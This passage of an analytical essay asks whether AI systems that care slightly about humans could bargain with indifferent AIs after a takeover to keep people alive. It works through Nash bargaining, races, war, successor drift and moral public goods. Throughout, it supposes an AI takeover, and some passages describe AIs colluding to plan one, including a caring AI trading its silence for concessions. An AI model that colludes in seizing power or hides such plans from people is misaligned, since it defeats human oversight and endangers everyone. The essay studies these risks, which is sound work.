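People have made trades like this for nature. In *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, Pelc (2025) describes how the charity Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount in 1987, in return for protected areas in the Amazon. More than 140 similar swaps have followed. Norway and other rich countries also pay to reduce deforestation in Brazil. In each case, the buyer cared more about the forest than the seller did, though the seller didn't have to be indifferent. Still, Ord finds strikingly little trade based on moral differences, compared with the enormous amount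 based on ordinary tastes.

### Fighting compared with compromise

The carers could also try to win control of the Earth by force. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, compares fighting with bargaining by imagining two human movements that compete for the first very capable AI, and with it the future. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild nature, including the suffering in it, while animal welfarists want to end that suffering, even if most wild habitats disappear. Each side values victory at 100 and defeat at 0. If they are equally strong and fight until one wins everything, each gets 50 on average.

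The two sides could instead agree to remove 60% of the suffering animals while keeping some of every species. They would start with the animals the ecologists care least about, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. This agreement might be worth about 60 to each side, and neither would risk losing everything.

In Tomasik's second case, the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning and the welfarists 20%. He assumes that if the welfarists get *a* points, the ecologists can still have 100 − *a*²/100. Giving the welfarists their first 20 points therefore takes only four from the ecologists. A standard formula for dividing the gains, which the next example also uses, gives the welfarists about 34 points and the ecologists about 88. Both sides do better than they would by fighting, and the weaker side gains more.

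Keeping humans alive could be a much smaller concession than any in this example. Suppose the carers have a 1% chance of winning a war for everything. If they fight, humans have about a 1% chance of survival, but if they trade for the humans' safety, survival could be nearly certain. Tomasik compares this with insurance, which is worth most to those who want one thing badly and can't risk losing it.

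Some systems would gain nothing from compromise except what a war would have destroyed. If one wants only paperclips, another wants only staples, and each values twice as many exactly twice as much, a guaranteed third of the universe is worth the same to either as a one-in-three chance of all of it. An agent that valued resources by the square of their amount would prefer to gamble, since half the universe would be worth only a quarter as much to it as the whole. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare. A majority made up of them might fight for the carers' share even if the carers offered a good trade for the Earth.

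### One bargain worked through

Suppose a group of caring AI systems has 1% of all power and gives human survival a weight of one in a million. It would then give up as much as 10^-8 of all resources to keep humans alive. The other systems would lose 10^-9 of all resources by sparing them. With 20 billion galaxies within reach, the caring systems would give up as many as 200, and the others would need at least 20 to make up for their loss. Any transfer between 20 and 200 galaxies would leave both sides better off.

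The mathematician John Nash found a way to choose one price from that range. He required four things of a settlement:

- No other agreement would be better for one side and at least as good for the other.
- Measuring a party's gains on a different scale changes nothing.
- Ruling out agreements that the parties wouldn't have chosen anyway changes nothing.
- Parties in identical positions get identical results.

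As *2-Player Nash and Nonsymmetric Bargaining Games* (2009) explains, only one settlement meets all four conditions. It is the one that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point, which is what each gets if they strike no bargain. If the price is P and both sides value resources in proportion to their amount, that product is

(10^-8 − P) × (P − 10^-9)

The first bracket is what the carers gain, and the second is what the others gain. The product is largest when the two gains are equal, which puts the price halfway between the limits:

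P = (10^-8 + 10^-9) / 2 = 5.5 × 10^-9

The carers pay 110 galaxies and each side gains 90.

This assumes equal bargaining power. In 1977 the economist Ehud Kalai dropped Nash's fourth condition, which allows one side to get more than the other. Each side then has a bargaining weight, and the two weights add up to one. According to *Applying the Nash Bargaining Solution for a Reasonable Royalty* (2020), the parties in effect first give each other what they would have had without a deal, then divide the rest according to these weights. If the carers' bargaining weight is w, the price is

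P = 10^-8 − w × (10^-8 − 10^-9)

With a weight of 0.1, they pay 9.1 × 10^-9, or 182 galaxies.

| Carers' bargaining weight | Price, as a share of all resources | Price in galaxies | Carers' gain in galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.9 × 10^-9 | 38 | 162 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 × 10^-9 | 110 | 90 |
| 0.1 | 9.1 × 10^-9 | 182 | 18 |
| 0.01 | 9.91 × 10^-9 | 198 | 2 |

Humans survive in every row. The carers' budget is their share of power multiplied by the weight they place on humans, and their bargaining power determines how much of that budget they have to spend. *Nash Equilibria in Optimal Reinsurance Bargaining* (2019) finds the same pattern when one insurer pays another to take over some of its risks. A seller with more bargaining power charges a higher premium, but the two companies still agree on the same cover.

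The number of indifferent systems whose consent is needed matters in a similar way. Kalai also showed that a bargain with unequal weights is equivalent to an equal one among more parties. A weight of 0.1 could therefore represent one caring group facing nine indifferent systems, each of which can veto the deal and takes a tenth of the gains. With 99 such systems, the caring group would give up about 198 galaxies. It would give up much less if only one system could build on Earth, because it would need only that system's consent.

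The deal is certain only if both sides know each other's limits. Suppose instead that an indifferent system thinks the carers' limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 200 galaxies, and that it can make only one, final demand. Its best choice is to demand 110 galaxies. The carers would accept that 45% of the time, but a deal that benefits both sides exists 90% of the time. Half the deals that could have saved humans would therefore fail. Asking the carers for their limit doesn't solve the problem because, as Pelc points out, parties to a moral trade have an incentive to misrepresent what they believe. Systems that could inspect one another's values would have less trouble.

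### What each side has without a deal

In this example, humans die if the parties don't agree. If the caring systems already held the Earth and could defend both it and the sunlight it needs, the others would have to trade for it. They would offer at most 20 galaxies and the carers would want at least 200, so there would be no deal. Humans would survive in both cases, but the carers would keep the 110 galaxies they would otherwise have given up.

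Holding the Earth matters less if the caring systems care too little. Suppose they would give up only two galaxies for humanity. That wouldn't be enough to get the Earth from the others, and if the caring systems held it themselves, they would gladly trade it for eleven. A system with a rule against handing people over to their deaths would refuse that trade, even if it would never have given up two galaxies to rescue them. Such a rule is therefore more useful in a system that already controls the Earth than in one that has to trade for it.

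Carers who can't defend what they hold are much worse off. If the indifferent systems could take the carers' 1% without much loss, an offer of 110 galaxies would give them nothing they couldn't already take. The carers' budget then depends on how much of their share they could keep in a fight. Tomasik expects compromises to reflect each side's chance of winning a fight, with more powerful sides getting more of what they want.

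A caring system might have the most to offer before a takeover, while the other systems still need its help. One participant in the online discussion *Why do they collude with each other* expects AIs that plan a takeover together to make sure each keeps some bargaining power afterwards, because they wouldn't want to rely on promises. A caring system among them could make the protection of humans a condition of joining. It could also refuse to join and warn people, which would give the others a reason to make concessions in return for its silence. A caring system whose help the others never needed would not have this opportunity.

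The carers can also improve their position by preparing a partial rescue. If they could scan everyone's brain without the others' permission, people would survive as uploads even without a deal. The carers would then be bargaining only to keep people physically alive as well, which might be worth less to them than the 20 galaxies the others would want. This would make it more likely that people survive in some form, but less likely that their bodies do.

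A group that expects to become stronger has a reason to wait for better terms, as Tomasik recommends for growing movements. He compares them to start-ups deciding whether to sell, and notes that waiting can go wrong. Groupon refused a $5.75 billion offer from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that by 2012. AIs that care about humans can't wait long if the Earth is heating up. But this deadline doesn't necessarily weaken their position, because the indifferent AIs can no longer trade human survival for anything once humans are dead.

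### Where a small group's leverage comes from

A minority can get more than its share of power suggests if it controls something the others need. Tomasik imagines a paperclip maximiser with twice as much power as a staple maximiser, so dividing resources by power would give the staple maximiser one third. If staples can be made with paperclips inside them, but not the other way round, the staple maximiser can offer to include paperclips in return for more than a third, and both would get more of what they want. Similarly, a caring system might hold a useful design or be able to build something the others want using few extra resources.

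A small group can also be pivotal. Ord gives the example of an independent senator who holds the balance of power and supports several of the government's major bills in return for one policy. Suppose decisions among AI systems require more than half of all power, and that two indifferent blocs have 45% each while the carers have 10%. Any two of the three can form a majority. The Shapley value, a standard measure of how much each party contributes to possible coalitions, is a third for each of them. If one bloc grows to 55%, the carers' value falls to zero, although they still have 10% of the power. A pivotal position is also insecure, because even in the first case the two large blocs could form a majority without the carers.

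A minority also does better if it cares intensely about one thing that others would readily give up. Pelc gives the example of a vegetarian who doesn't mind which software she uses and an open-source campaigner who doesn't mind what he eats. Each can adopt the other's rule for a year with little inconvenience. Moorhouse and MacAskill apply the idea to the future. One group might get the Milky Way for a pleasant, ordinary civilisation, while a group that wants as much happiness as possible gets every other galaxy. Both would have nearly everything they wanted, even if one had started with much less power.

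However, a minority that cares more about humans may have to give up more to protect them. If the carers in the worked example doubled their weight on humans, they would be willing to give up as many as 400 galaxies, and the equal bargain would rise from 110 to 210. The deal would be safer, but the others could ask for part of the extra galaxies the carers were willing to give up.

The carers' best trading partners are systems that want something entirely different. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine Annie and Bob, who value worship but worship different gods, and Claudia, who cares about the environment. Annie can probably gain more by trading with Claudia than with Bob, because time spent worshipping one god can't also be spent worshipping the other. Similarly, a system that wants iron and sunlight could accept them from somewhere other than Earth. But a system that wants to remake humans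 to fit its own ideal wants the same people the carers do, so it would be much harder to satisfy with distant galaxies.

### Why a worthwhile deal might not happen

The majority might not allow the minority to trade for anything. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that under majority rule, the majority could ban something it cares little about but a minority values highly. Suppose the systems vote on whether to leave the Earth alone. Ninety-nine that slightly prefer to use it would outvote one that would give up hundreds of galaxies to protect it, since votes don't measure how much anyone cares. The minority would do better if it could trade votes, or if the rules let it compensate the others for a different decision. Indifferent systems would have no reason to forbid such deals, because they would benefit from them. But they might have adopted general rules for dividing up the solar system before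 anyone raised the subject of humans.

Trade also needs a way to enforce agreements. Moorhouse and MacAskill hope that superintelligence will make contracts impossible to break, while Ord discusses the methods people use now, such as repeated dealings and deposits that a cheat forfeits. The majority would have to keep sparing humans indefinitely, so if the minority handed over everything at once, the majority would have no reason to continue. Instalments would help, as long as the minority stayed strong enough to withhold the next one.

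Even with perfect enforcement, a buyer can't easily tell whether it is paying for something it would have got anyway. Ord calls this a problem of counterfactual trust. Victoria would waste her money if she paid a man to give up meat when he was about to become a vegetarian. Ord adds that someone who thinks animals don't matter might start eating meat in the hope of being paid to stop. Likewise, if carers were known to pay for human lives, an indifferent system could invent plans for the Earth so that they would pay it to drop the plans, or it could make outright threats.

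A caring system may also prefer to use its resources for something other than saving humans. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt makes a similar point about outsiders who might give AIs resources to keep humans alive, saying that almost all of them might prefer to spend those resources on something else. A system that cared about weak creatures in general might find that 110 galaxies could support vastly more new people than the eight billion already on Earth, and create a new population instead. The deal is more likely if the system cares about the people already alive, or if others that do can contribute resources.

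Some caring systems might also object to trading for human lives at all. Pelc surveyed about 4,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election and found that large majorities seemed open to moral trades over party politics or abortion, though people with stronger views were less willing. Respondents' most common worry was whether the other side would keep its word, and their second was discomfort with treating beliefs as something to trade. A system trained on human writing might have the same discomfort. It might refuse to give anything in exchange for lives that it thought nobody had a right to take, even if people died as a result.

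### Britain's payment to slave owners

Some opponents of slavery in Britain objected to paying slave owners because compensation implied that people could be property, but Parliament paid anyway. According to *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835-43* (Anson and Bennett, 2022), the Act of August 1833 freed more than 800,000 enslaved Africans, and £20 million for their owners was part of the compromise that helped to secure it. That is about £25 for each person freed.

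The Irish Statute Book's *Slavery Abolition Act, 1833* shows that this money came from the Consolidated Fund, the British government's main account for tax revenue, and not from the campaigners themselves. Fowler (2020), in *Britain's Slave Owner Compensation Loan, reparations and tax havenry*, puts the sum at 40% of the Treasury's annual income and about 5% of the economy's yearly output. The government borrowed it, and taxpayers finished paying off the debt only in 2015. Many of those taxpayers didn't care about the colonies in the 1830s or were born long afterwards, so a committed movement had persuaded a state to spend other people's money on its cause.

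It could do this because it had political power. Petitions against slavery had gathered more than a million signatures, and the Reform Act of 1832 had given the vote to more people likely to sympathise while reducing the planters' influence in Parliament. A great revolt in Jamaica at the end of 1831 had shown that keeping people enslaved could be expensive and dangerous. Parliament had authority over the colonies and could have ended slavery there without paying. The payment overcame the owners' resistance, but they also had a reason to settle because a later Parliament might offer them less or nothing.

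The case shows that people with moral aims can buy out powerful opponents, even at a far higher price than a billionth of all resources. But a world run by AI systems would differ politically, mostly in ways that make the comparison less encouraging. The owners and the campaigners lived under one government, which could collect taxes and enforce the settlement. A caring minority of AIs might have no such government and would probably have to use its own resources. Enslaved people could make slavery harder to maintain by rebelling, whereas humans after a takeover would have no comparable power. The owners also wanted enslaved people alive because they profited from those people's work, but an indifferent AI might have no use for humans and want only the place where they lived.

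The enslaved people took no part in the negotiations over their freedom, and the terms reflected this. Fowler notes that they received no money. Full Fact's *This is what we know about the government loan* describes how most of them then had to keep working without pay for several years as "apprentices". Humans would be in the same position if a caring AI bargained for them. It might secure their lives but agree to conditions they would never have accepted, particularly if it had to concede more to the other AIs for every improvement in how humans were treated.

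## When would a caring minority lose before it could bargain?

AI systems that care about humans can trade distant galaxies for human survival only if they still exist, still care and still have something to offer when the bargaining starts. Before then, rivals might conquer or outgrow them, the two sides might end up in a war neither wanted, or the caring systems might change their own values while trying to keep up with their rivals.

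### Holding on to a share of power

A small group doesn't have to lose ground to larger ones. Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) considers the idea that whatever strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size could use an analogous one and gain about as much. The influence has to be flexible, like money or computing power, so that its owner can use it later for any purpose. The name comes from a proof that the second player can't have a winning strategy in games such as noughts and crosses. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy, since an extra move never hurts. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible.

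The same reasoning applies fairly well to AI systems. If a hundred systems have equal resources and compete equally well, each can expect about a hundredth of the future. A system whose goal is paperclips and one whose goal is happy people would both build factories, computers and defences, and they would act differently only when they began using what they had gained for those goals. Christiano offered this as an assumption to use in other arguments, and he accepts that it can fail.

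Some of the failures Christiano discusses with the computer engineer Wei Dai mostly affect people. Dai points out that people make mistakes and may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano worries that some will hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. A caring AI as capable as its rivals should avoid both errors. But it could still have less influence over the long-term future if it cares less about that future than its rivals do, though Christiano expects this to reduce its share once rather than repeatedly. For example, an AI that cares mainly about the people alive today might spend resources on them while its rivals invest.

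Having to protect fragile humans is a worse handicap. The best strategy for gaining power might involve heating the Earth or fighting across it, and a system that must keep humans alive can't use that strategy. It also has to guard them, while its rivals don't. Moving people into shelters would reduce the problem, and uploading them would nearly remove it, because a system can keep copies of an upload in many places. But the system would have to do either before the fighting began.

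Scruples can also be a disadvantage, because a rival without a rule against killing or deceiving people has more strategies to choose from. Dai sees a similar tension in any AI that defers to what people currently want. If people refused to leave their homes, an AI that respected that would have to defend eight billion people where they were.

The argument from equal play also doesn't cover ninety-nine systems acting together against one. If each side's chance of winning a war is proportional to its resources, a caring group with 10% of the power has a 10% chance against all the others combined. If the chance is proportional to the square of its resources, because a large force can concentrate on a small one, the caring group's chance falls to about 1.2%. A small group would be much safer if defence were easier than attack, but nobody knows whether that will be true of future weapons.

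### What a pause costs in a race

Rivals can also defeat a caring system by growing faster. If every system stops growing for a month while one of them moves people to safety, together they lose less than a billionth of what they could ever have. But if only the caring system stops and its rivals double in size that month, its size relative to each of them halves. The table shows what happens to a system that starts with 10% of all power and stops growing.

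| Length of pause | Share left if rivals double monthly | Share left if rivals double yearly |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 5.3% | 9.5% |
| Three months | 1.4% | 8.5% |
| Six months | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| One year | 0.003% | 5.3% |

If shares at the end of the race determine who gets the rest of the universe, a caring system that pauses for one month in the faster race loses almost half of everything it would have had. It would accept that loss only if it put a weight of nearly one half on humans. In the slower race, a weight of about one twentieth would be enough. Both weights are far larger than those needed when all the systems wait together, because a system with 10% of the power could then compensate all the others for a month's delay with less than a billionth of its own resources.

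The faster race may never happen. Binder's figures for an economy run by machines suggest a doubling time of about a year, and longer at the start. A system that cares about people also wouldn't have to stop everything to protect them. Building shelters is a job of roughly fixed size, so if it would take 10% of the system's output now, it would take about 0.01% after ten doublings, which is a reason to wait. But twelve doublings of today's industry, if all of it stayed on Earth, would eventually warm the planet by about 40°C, and in the faster race those doublings would take a year. Rescuing people would therefore take the smallest share of output just before the planet becomes unliveable, when a mistake or an attack would leave no time to try again.

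Most of the racers would prefer an agreement to slow down, since racing wastes resources that all of them want. An agreement is harder to reach with a system that wants growth for its own sake. Such a system might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner and not consider that a waste. The others would have to restrain it or keep up with it.

### Whether competition wears concern away

Competition could also change which systems exist. Some AI systems will be better than others at gaining resources and at building successors that resemble them, and their descendants will make up a growing share of the population. If caring about humans doesn't help with either, it could slowly disappear, even if many of the first systems cared.

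Raemon's *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* (2025) makes this case from generous assumptions: the early AIs are fairly nice, defences catch most of those that run out of control, and the Earth starts out as a protected zone. Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, still guesses that most biological humans would die or die out within 10 to 80 years. Some lines of AIs would set out to take as much as they could, and only one would have to start. The other AIs can tolerate this while the solar system has unclaimed resources. Once those run out, anyone who wants to grow has to take from somebody else, and the humans who hold the Earth can't defend it.

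Raemon compares the temptation to playing Factorio, a game about building an automated factory on an alien planet. Raemon tried not to harm the planet's native creatures, and lost a lot of time by giving up an oil field in the middle of one of their colonies. As the factory grew, destroying a small encampment near one of its mines became easy and increasingly tempting. A game that rewards growth is weak evidence about AI systems, but it illustrates how real scruples repeatedly put a player at a disadvantage to one who has none.

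How quickly concern for humans would disappear depends on how much it holds a system back. Competition would take a very long time to remove concern that used only a millionth of a system's output, but would much more quickly remove concern that put the system at a large disadvantage at a critical moment, like the pause in the table. A system that came to believe that only winning mattered could also drop its concern in an afternoon, before competition removed it.

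Optimists reply that competition favours patience more than indifference to people. Until the competition ends, a system that cares about people and the distant future can behave exactly like one that wants only power, so competition can't favour either. Afterwards, the caring system can spend what it has won on people.

This is a good answer for any goal that can wait. A system that wants to build a beautiful galaxy loses almost nothing by starting a thousand years late, but humans won't last a thousand years on a planet that is too hot to live on. A patient system that cares about humans therefore has to shelter them or record their brains during the race, and can postpone only its other goals. The earliest systems may also be impatient or confused about their aims, as people are, and competition could then remove their concern for humans before patient systems became common.

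The outcome depends largely on when the systems learn to make agreements that hold. Raemon accepts that superintelligences could agree to stop this kind of selection, but thinks they would have to do it early, while those that care about anything besides growth are still dominant. During a one-year delay, such fast minds might live through hundreds or thousands of years of subjective time and produce many generations of successors.

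### Why parties that could bargain might fight

Even strong and patient systems might fail to reach a deal. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein applies political scientists' explanations of war to a conflict between humans and AIs with roughly human-level power. He doesn't discuss wars between AI systems, but most of the explanations apply to any two armed parties.

He starts with a reason to expect peace. Two sides want the same pot of resources, and a war would destroy a fraction d of it. If one side's chance of winning is p, it can expect p(1 − d) of the pot from fighting. With an even chance and 20% destroyed, each side expects 40%, so both would prefer any peaceful split that gives each more than that. Such splits exist because peace preserves the 20% that a war would destroy.

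If the carers have a 10% chance of winning, they expect 8% of the pot from a war and the others expect 72%, so both sides do better with any deal that gives the carers between 8% and 28%. But if the carers think their chance is 40% while the others still think it is 10%, the carers will demand at least 32%, the others will concede at most 28%, and no deal is possible. In general, no deal is possible when the carers rate their chance of winning more than d/(1 − d) higher than the others rate it, where d is the share of the pot that a war would destroy. Here d is 20%, so the limit is 25 percentage points.

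That margin could be far smaller for systems that care about all the resources they could ever reach. A war whose only lasting effect was to delay expansion by five years would put only about a billionth of those resources out of reach. If both sides valued resources in proportion to their amount, almost any disagreement about who would win could rule out a deal. The margin would be larger if the war might do permanent damage, or if the systems preferred a certain share to a gamble. Carers would probably prefer certainty, because humans could die even in a war that the carers won.

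Goldstein expects humans and AIs to disagree about their chances in a war because test scores don't translate into odds of victory, the weapons would be new, and the two sides have never fought before. Uncertainty alone doesn't cause war, he adds, since two equally uncertain parties can still agree on the odds. AI systems with similar designs might analyse the evidence similarly and reach similar estimates. Goldstein also suggests building AIs with very different architectures to make it harder for them to coordinate against people. Such variety may make it likelier that at least one system cares about people, but after a takeover it could also prevent that system from negotiating the deal they need.

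A deal can also fail because one side is getting stronger. Suppose the carers have a 30% chance of winning a war now but only 10% next year, a war would destroy 10% of the pot, and nearly all of the pot gets divided later. Fighting now is worth 27% of the pot to the carers, while the best deal they could get next year is 19%. The others could promise them more than 27%, but next year they would have no reason to keep the promise. So the carers might attack now, or the others might strike first to prevent it. Goldstein notes that sudden jumps in power are more dangerous than gradual change, and that self-improving AIs could produce very large jumps.

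Some agreements change the balance of power. Goldstein's example is the Golan Heights in 1967, where whoever held the high ground would gain a decisive military advantage, so neither side could safely concede it. A deal to keep industry off the Earth could have the same problem. If one system's factories were mostly on Earth and another's mostly in space, the deal would weaken the first.

Once a war began, each side would have to trust the other to hold back for the war to stay limited. In Goldstein's illustration, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side therefore benefits from holding back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. Human armies limit wars partly through obvious dividing lines, such as a coastline or the ban on poison gas, and partly because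 both sides have civilians to lose. In a war between a caring system and an indifferent one, only the caring system would have people it wanted to save. Its rival would get nothing comparable in return for sparing them, and might hit them anyway if data centres were in their cities.

Goldstein mentions one remedy from the physicist Leo Szilard, who proposed in 1955 that hostile powers publish lists of what they would destroy in retaliation for each attack. A caring system could announce which of its rival's computing clusters it would destroy for each city lost. This would work only if the caring system were strong enough to carry out the threat.

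AI systems might avoid many of these failures because they may have better ways to establish trust. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from If Anyone Builds It, suggests that they could inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves to be visibly trustworthy, or jointly build a third system to represent them all. This would do much to solve the problem of promises, because if a rising system could prove that it would keep its word once it was stronger, the carers in the example would have no reason to fight now.

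Inspection is less useful for predicting who would win, since two honest systems can disagree about an untried weapon. It may also come too late. It may even endanger a weak system, because a rival that can read its plans can find the gaps in its defences. A very weak system may never be offered a deal. Goldstein says that bargaining models don't apply when one side is overwhelmingly stronger, just as they don't apply to people stepping on anthills.

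### Successors that care less

A joint successor, meaning a system that all the parties agree to build, could be the safest outcome for a weak group that cares about humans. If the successor served each party's aims in proportion to that party's power, even a group that held 1% of all power and gave humans one millionth of the weight in its aims would bring enough concern to keep people alive. Nobody could then remove that concern by conquering the group, because it would be part of the successor.

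Before any merger, though, competition would push each system to make itself more capable or to build a more capable successor. A caring system would then have to make a more capable mind keep the right aims, which its own developers failed to do. It would be more intelligent than they were, and might understand its own workings better. But the concern for humans it was trying to pass on would be very small, and could be easy to lose without anyone noticing.

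Small risks add up over many generations. If each new successor has a 1% chance of losing the concern for humans, the chance that the concern survives a hundred generations is about 37%. With a 0.1% risk each time, it is about 90%. The carer can lower the risk by testing each successor thoroughly, but testing slows it down in a race. A rival that pursues only growth needs fewer tests, because it soon becomes obvious when a successor is bad at growing.

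Having several caring systems would help if they lost their concern at random. If five separate lines start out caring and each has a 37% chance of continuing to care, there is a 90% chance that at least one does. This advantage disappears if the same competitive pressure pushes every line the same way.

Self-modification could also make concern for humans more secure. Raemon points out that a nice superintelligence that was tempted to take from the weak could change itself to remove the temptation. A system that foresaw the effects of competition would have good reason to make this change early. Whether it could do so without falling behind its rivals would depend on how much they gained by staying ruthless.

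### Would rival systems keep the law?

Most of these dangers would shrink if AI systems lived under laws that protected the weak as well as the strong. Matthew Barnett, who co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, thinks AIs would have good reasons to accept such laws. In online discussions he has argued that seizing the world is risky, and that powerful agents usually do better by trading under stable laws than by fighting. Humans would be no threat to AIs that had become far more capable than them, and the AIs could become much richer than people without robbing them.

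Barnett thinks robbing humans would also set a bad precedent. Working people could vote to confiscate the wealth of everyone over 80, but they would then have to worry about losing their own wealth when they grew old. Newer models will likewise overtake each generation of AIs, so each generation would have a reason to defend the property of those who can no longer compete. Humans could live on pensions and on income from the capital they already owned. Barnett doesn't think peace is guaranteed, and is very worried about what a large war between AIs would do to people.

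On the podcast AXRP, in *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), the legal scholar Peter Salib proposes first giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue people, which he argues would make them less likely to attack humanity. Both his argument and Barnett's are stronger for preventing a takeover than for protecting humans after one, because AIs that have taken power from humans and kept it have already broken the precedent that was supposed to restrain them.

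If Anyone Builds It replies that AIs could agree to respect each other's property without ever considering that the Earth might belong to humans. People don't think a farmer is a thief for taking eggs from his own hens. Even if humans legally owned most property at first, they might not keep it. If a city's laws gave all the power to mice, its human inhabitants would still soon be in charge.

History supports this reply. European states had well-developed property law at home while they divided up Africa with little regard for what Africans wanted, and taking land there didn't make them doubt their own property rights. People fear a precedent only if they can imagine it being applied to them. Humans and AIs would be easy to tell apart, so AIs could agree to take property from humans but not from each other. It would be much harder to draw a line between an ageing AI and a slightly newer one.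 Fear of being next could therefore protect old AIs quite well while doing very little for humans.

AI systems may also need law less than people do. *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene*, a 2024 lecture at the University of Oxford, traces the value of law to human limitations. People can remember and process only so much, are prone to bias, and struggle to coordinate in large numbers. Agents without those limitations have less reason to value law. They might still want secure property, but enforce it by inspecting each other instead of going to court.

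Secure property among AIs could still save humans if one of the owners cared about them. Taking eggs from a neighbour's hen is theft, even though the hen has no rights. Similarly, other systems might leave people alone because a caring system had a recognised claim to protect them and the place where they lived. The caring system would need enough power to establish that claim when the AIs first divided things up. After that, the others' fear that their own property could be seized next would help protect the claim, and the caring system could become weaker than them without losing the people in its care.

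## If every system cares only a little, will any of them act?

A right to protect humans is useful only if some system wants to exercise it. Most of the argument so far assumes that some system cares enough to shelter people itself or to compensate the others for sparing them. Perhaps no system cares that much, but many care slightly. Human survival would then be a moral public good, meaning something many agents value for its own sake, so each would like the others to supply the resources for it.

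In *Moral public goods*, Christiano (2020) explains the idea with a kingdom of a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants, and cares as much about himself as about all the peasants together. A coin does 10,000 times as much good for a peasant as for a noble, but the noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about himself. Giving a coin away is therefore worth only a hundredth as much to him as keeping it, so he keeps it. If a tax took one coin from every noble and gave it to the peasants, they would gain a thousand coins. Each noble would value that gain ten times as much as the coin he lost, so he would vote for the tax.

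Christiano was disputing a claim by the libertarian David Friedman, who wrote that the hungry don't need politicians, because if almost everyone wants them fed, some kind soul will feed them anyway. A reader defended Friedman by pointing out that generosity varies, so a population willing to vote for the tax would probably include somebody willing to give. Christiano replied that giving on your own takes far more generosity than voting for the tax, a thousand times more for the nobles and over a million times more in a country like the United States. The factor is roughly the number of people who would pay the tax. The hope that one AI among many will save humanity is similar to Friedman's claim, but with five AI systems the factor would be only five, and systems could easily differ that much in how much they care.

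### A million owners of galaxies

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a scenario in which a million people each own a distant galaxy, which they can fill with simulations of themselves or with something everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. Each person values their own simulations a thousand times as much as the same amount of the shared good, and doesn't value other people's simulations at all. Without an agreement, everyone chooses simulations. If they all switch, each gets a million times as much of something worth a thousandth as much, and is a thousand times as well off. If N agents value the private good k times as much as the shared one, switching makes each of them N/k times as well off, so they gain only if N is larger than k.

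Forethought also works through a version with ordinary needs such as food and shelter, which matter less as people get more of them. In this version, the world has $100 trillion to spend, and everyone values private projects 5 billion times as much as the shared good.

| Who controls the money | Ordinary needs | Private projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | nearly $100 trillion | nothing |
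| 10 billion people who don't coordinate | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | nothing |
| 10 billion people who coordinate | $1 trillion | nothing | $99 trillion |

Dividing the money among more people doesn't increase funding for the shared good unless they also coordinate. When they do, for each dollar one person agrees to contribute, everyone else contributes a dollar too, for a total of $10 billion. If there were fewer than 5 billion people, they would buy none of the shared good even if they coordinated perfectly.

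These results assume that doubling the amount of either good doubles its value to people, and Forethought warns that other preferences give different results. Some people spend a fixed fraction of their money on good causes however much good it does, so coordination wouldn't change how much they spend. Dividing power can even reduce spending on the shared good if private wants can be fully satisfied. Suppose there are 100 units of resources, and every agent wants one unit for itself before it spends anything on others. A sole ruler takes one unit and spends 99 on the shared good. A hundred agents take one each and leave nothing, unless they value the shared good enough to make contributing jointly worthwhile.

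### Sharing the cost of human survival

Keeping people physically alive might take about a billionth of all resources, or 20 galaxies. Suppose a thousand equally powerful AI systems have different aims, but each would give up at most a fifth of a galaxy for humans to survive. None of them would give up 20 galaxies alone, and neither would a single ruler with the same preferences. But together they would give up as many as 200, and each would need to give up only a fiftieth of a galaxy if they split the 20 equally. Having more systems could therefore save humans even if none of them cares more than a single ruler would.

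Five such systems would together give up only one galaxy, so people would die. For five systems to save them, each would have to value human survival at four galaxies or more. Sharing means each system needs to care only a fifth as much as one acting alone, but that helps only a little, given how widely estimates of an AI's concern for humans vary.

The example also assumes that a system would give up the same number of galaxies however many it owned. If each system instead devotes a fixed fraction of its resources to humans, a thousand systems together contribute as much as one ruler who owns everything and devotes the same fraction. Pooling contributions then only makes up for the division of power. If all thousand contribute, each needs to put no more weight on humans than a sole ruler would.

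Having many systems makes sharing more worthwhile only if their private aims differ. If all thousand wanted the same kind of paperclip, every galaxy spent on humans would be a loss to all of them, and they would let people die just as a single ruler would. Copies of one system therefore don't help unless each copy wants resources for itself.

The systems do, however, have to want the same thing for humans. If one wants people left alone on Earth, another is content with uploads and a third wants to build an improved version of humanity, their combined budget might not be enough for any of the three. Contributors can also leave for narrower causes. In an example from Forethought, a nationalist values his nation's benefit a hundred times as much as a good that everyone shares. If a tenth of the world belongs to his nation, he does ten times better by pooling money with his compatriots than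 with everyone. AI systems that cared slightly about humans and more about other AIs might likewise pool their resources for AIs.

Survival is easier to agree on than more ambitious goals. Systems that disagree about how people should live could still agree to rescue them and settle their disagreement later, provided they all care about the people already alive.

### When one payer would be enough

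Even if several systems each care enough to carry out the whole rescue alone, they might all wait for another to do it. Diekmann (1985) analysed this problem as a game in *Volunteer's Dilemma*. Each of n players gains b if at least one of them acts, and anyone who acts loses c, which is smaller than b. A player would rather act than have nobody act, but would most like somebody else to do it.

Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, works out what happens if the players are identical, choose at the same moment and all follow the same strategy. Each then acts with some probability p. A player who acts gets b − c for certain. A player who waits gets b unless the other n − 1 players all wait too. The players are willing to leave the choice to chance only if acting and waiting are equally good, which requires

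(1 − p)^(n−1) = c/b

The chance that nobody acts is (1 − p)^n, which is therefore

(c/b)^(n/(n−1))

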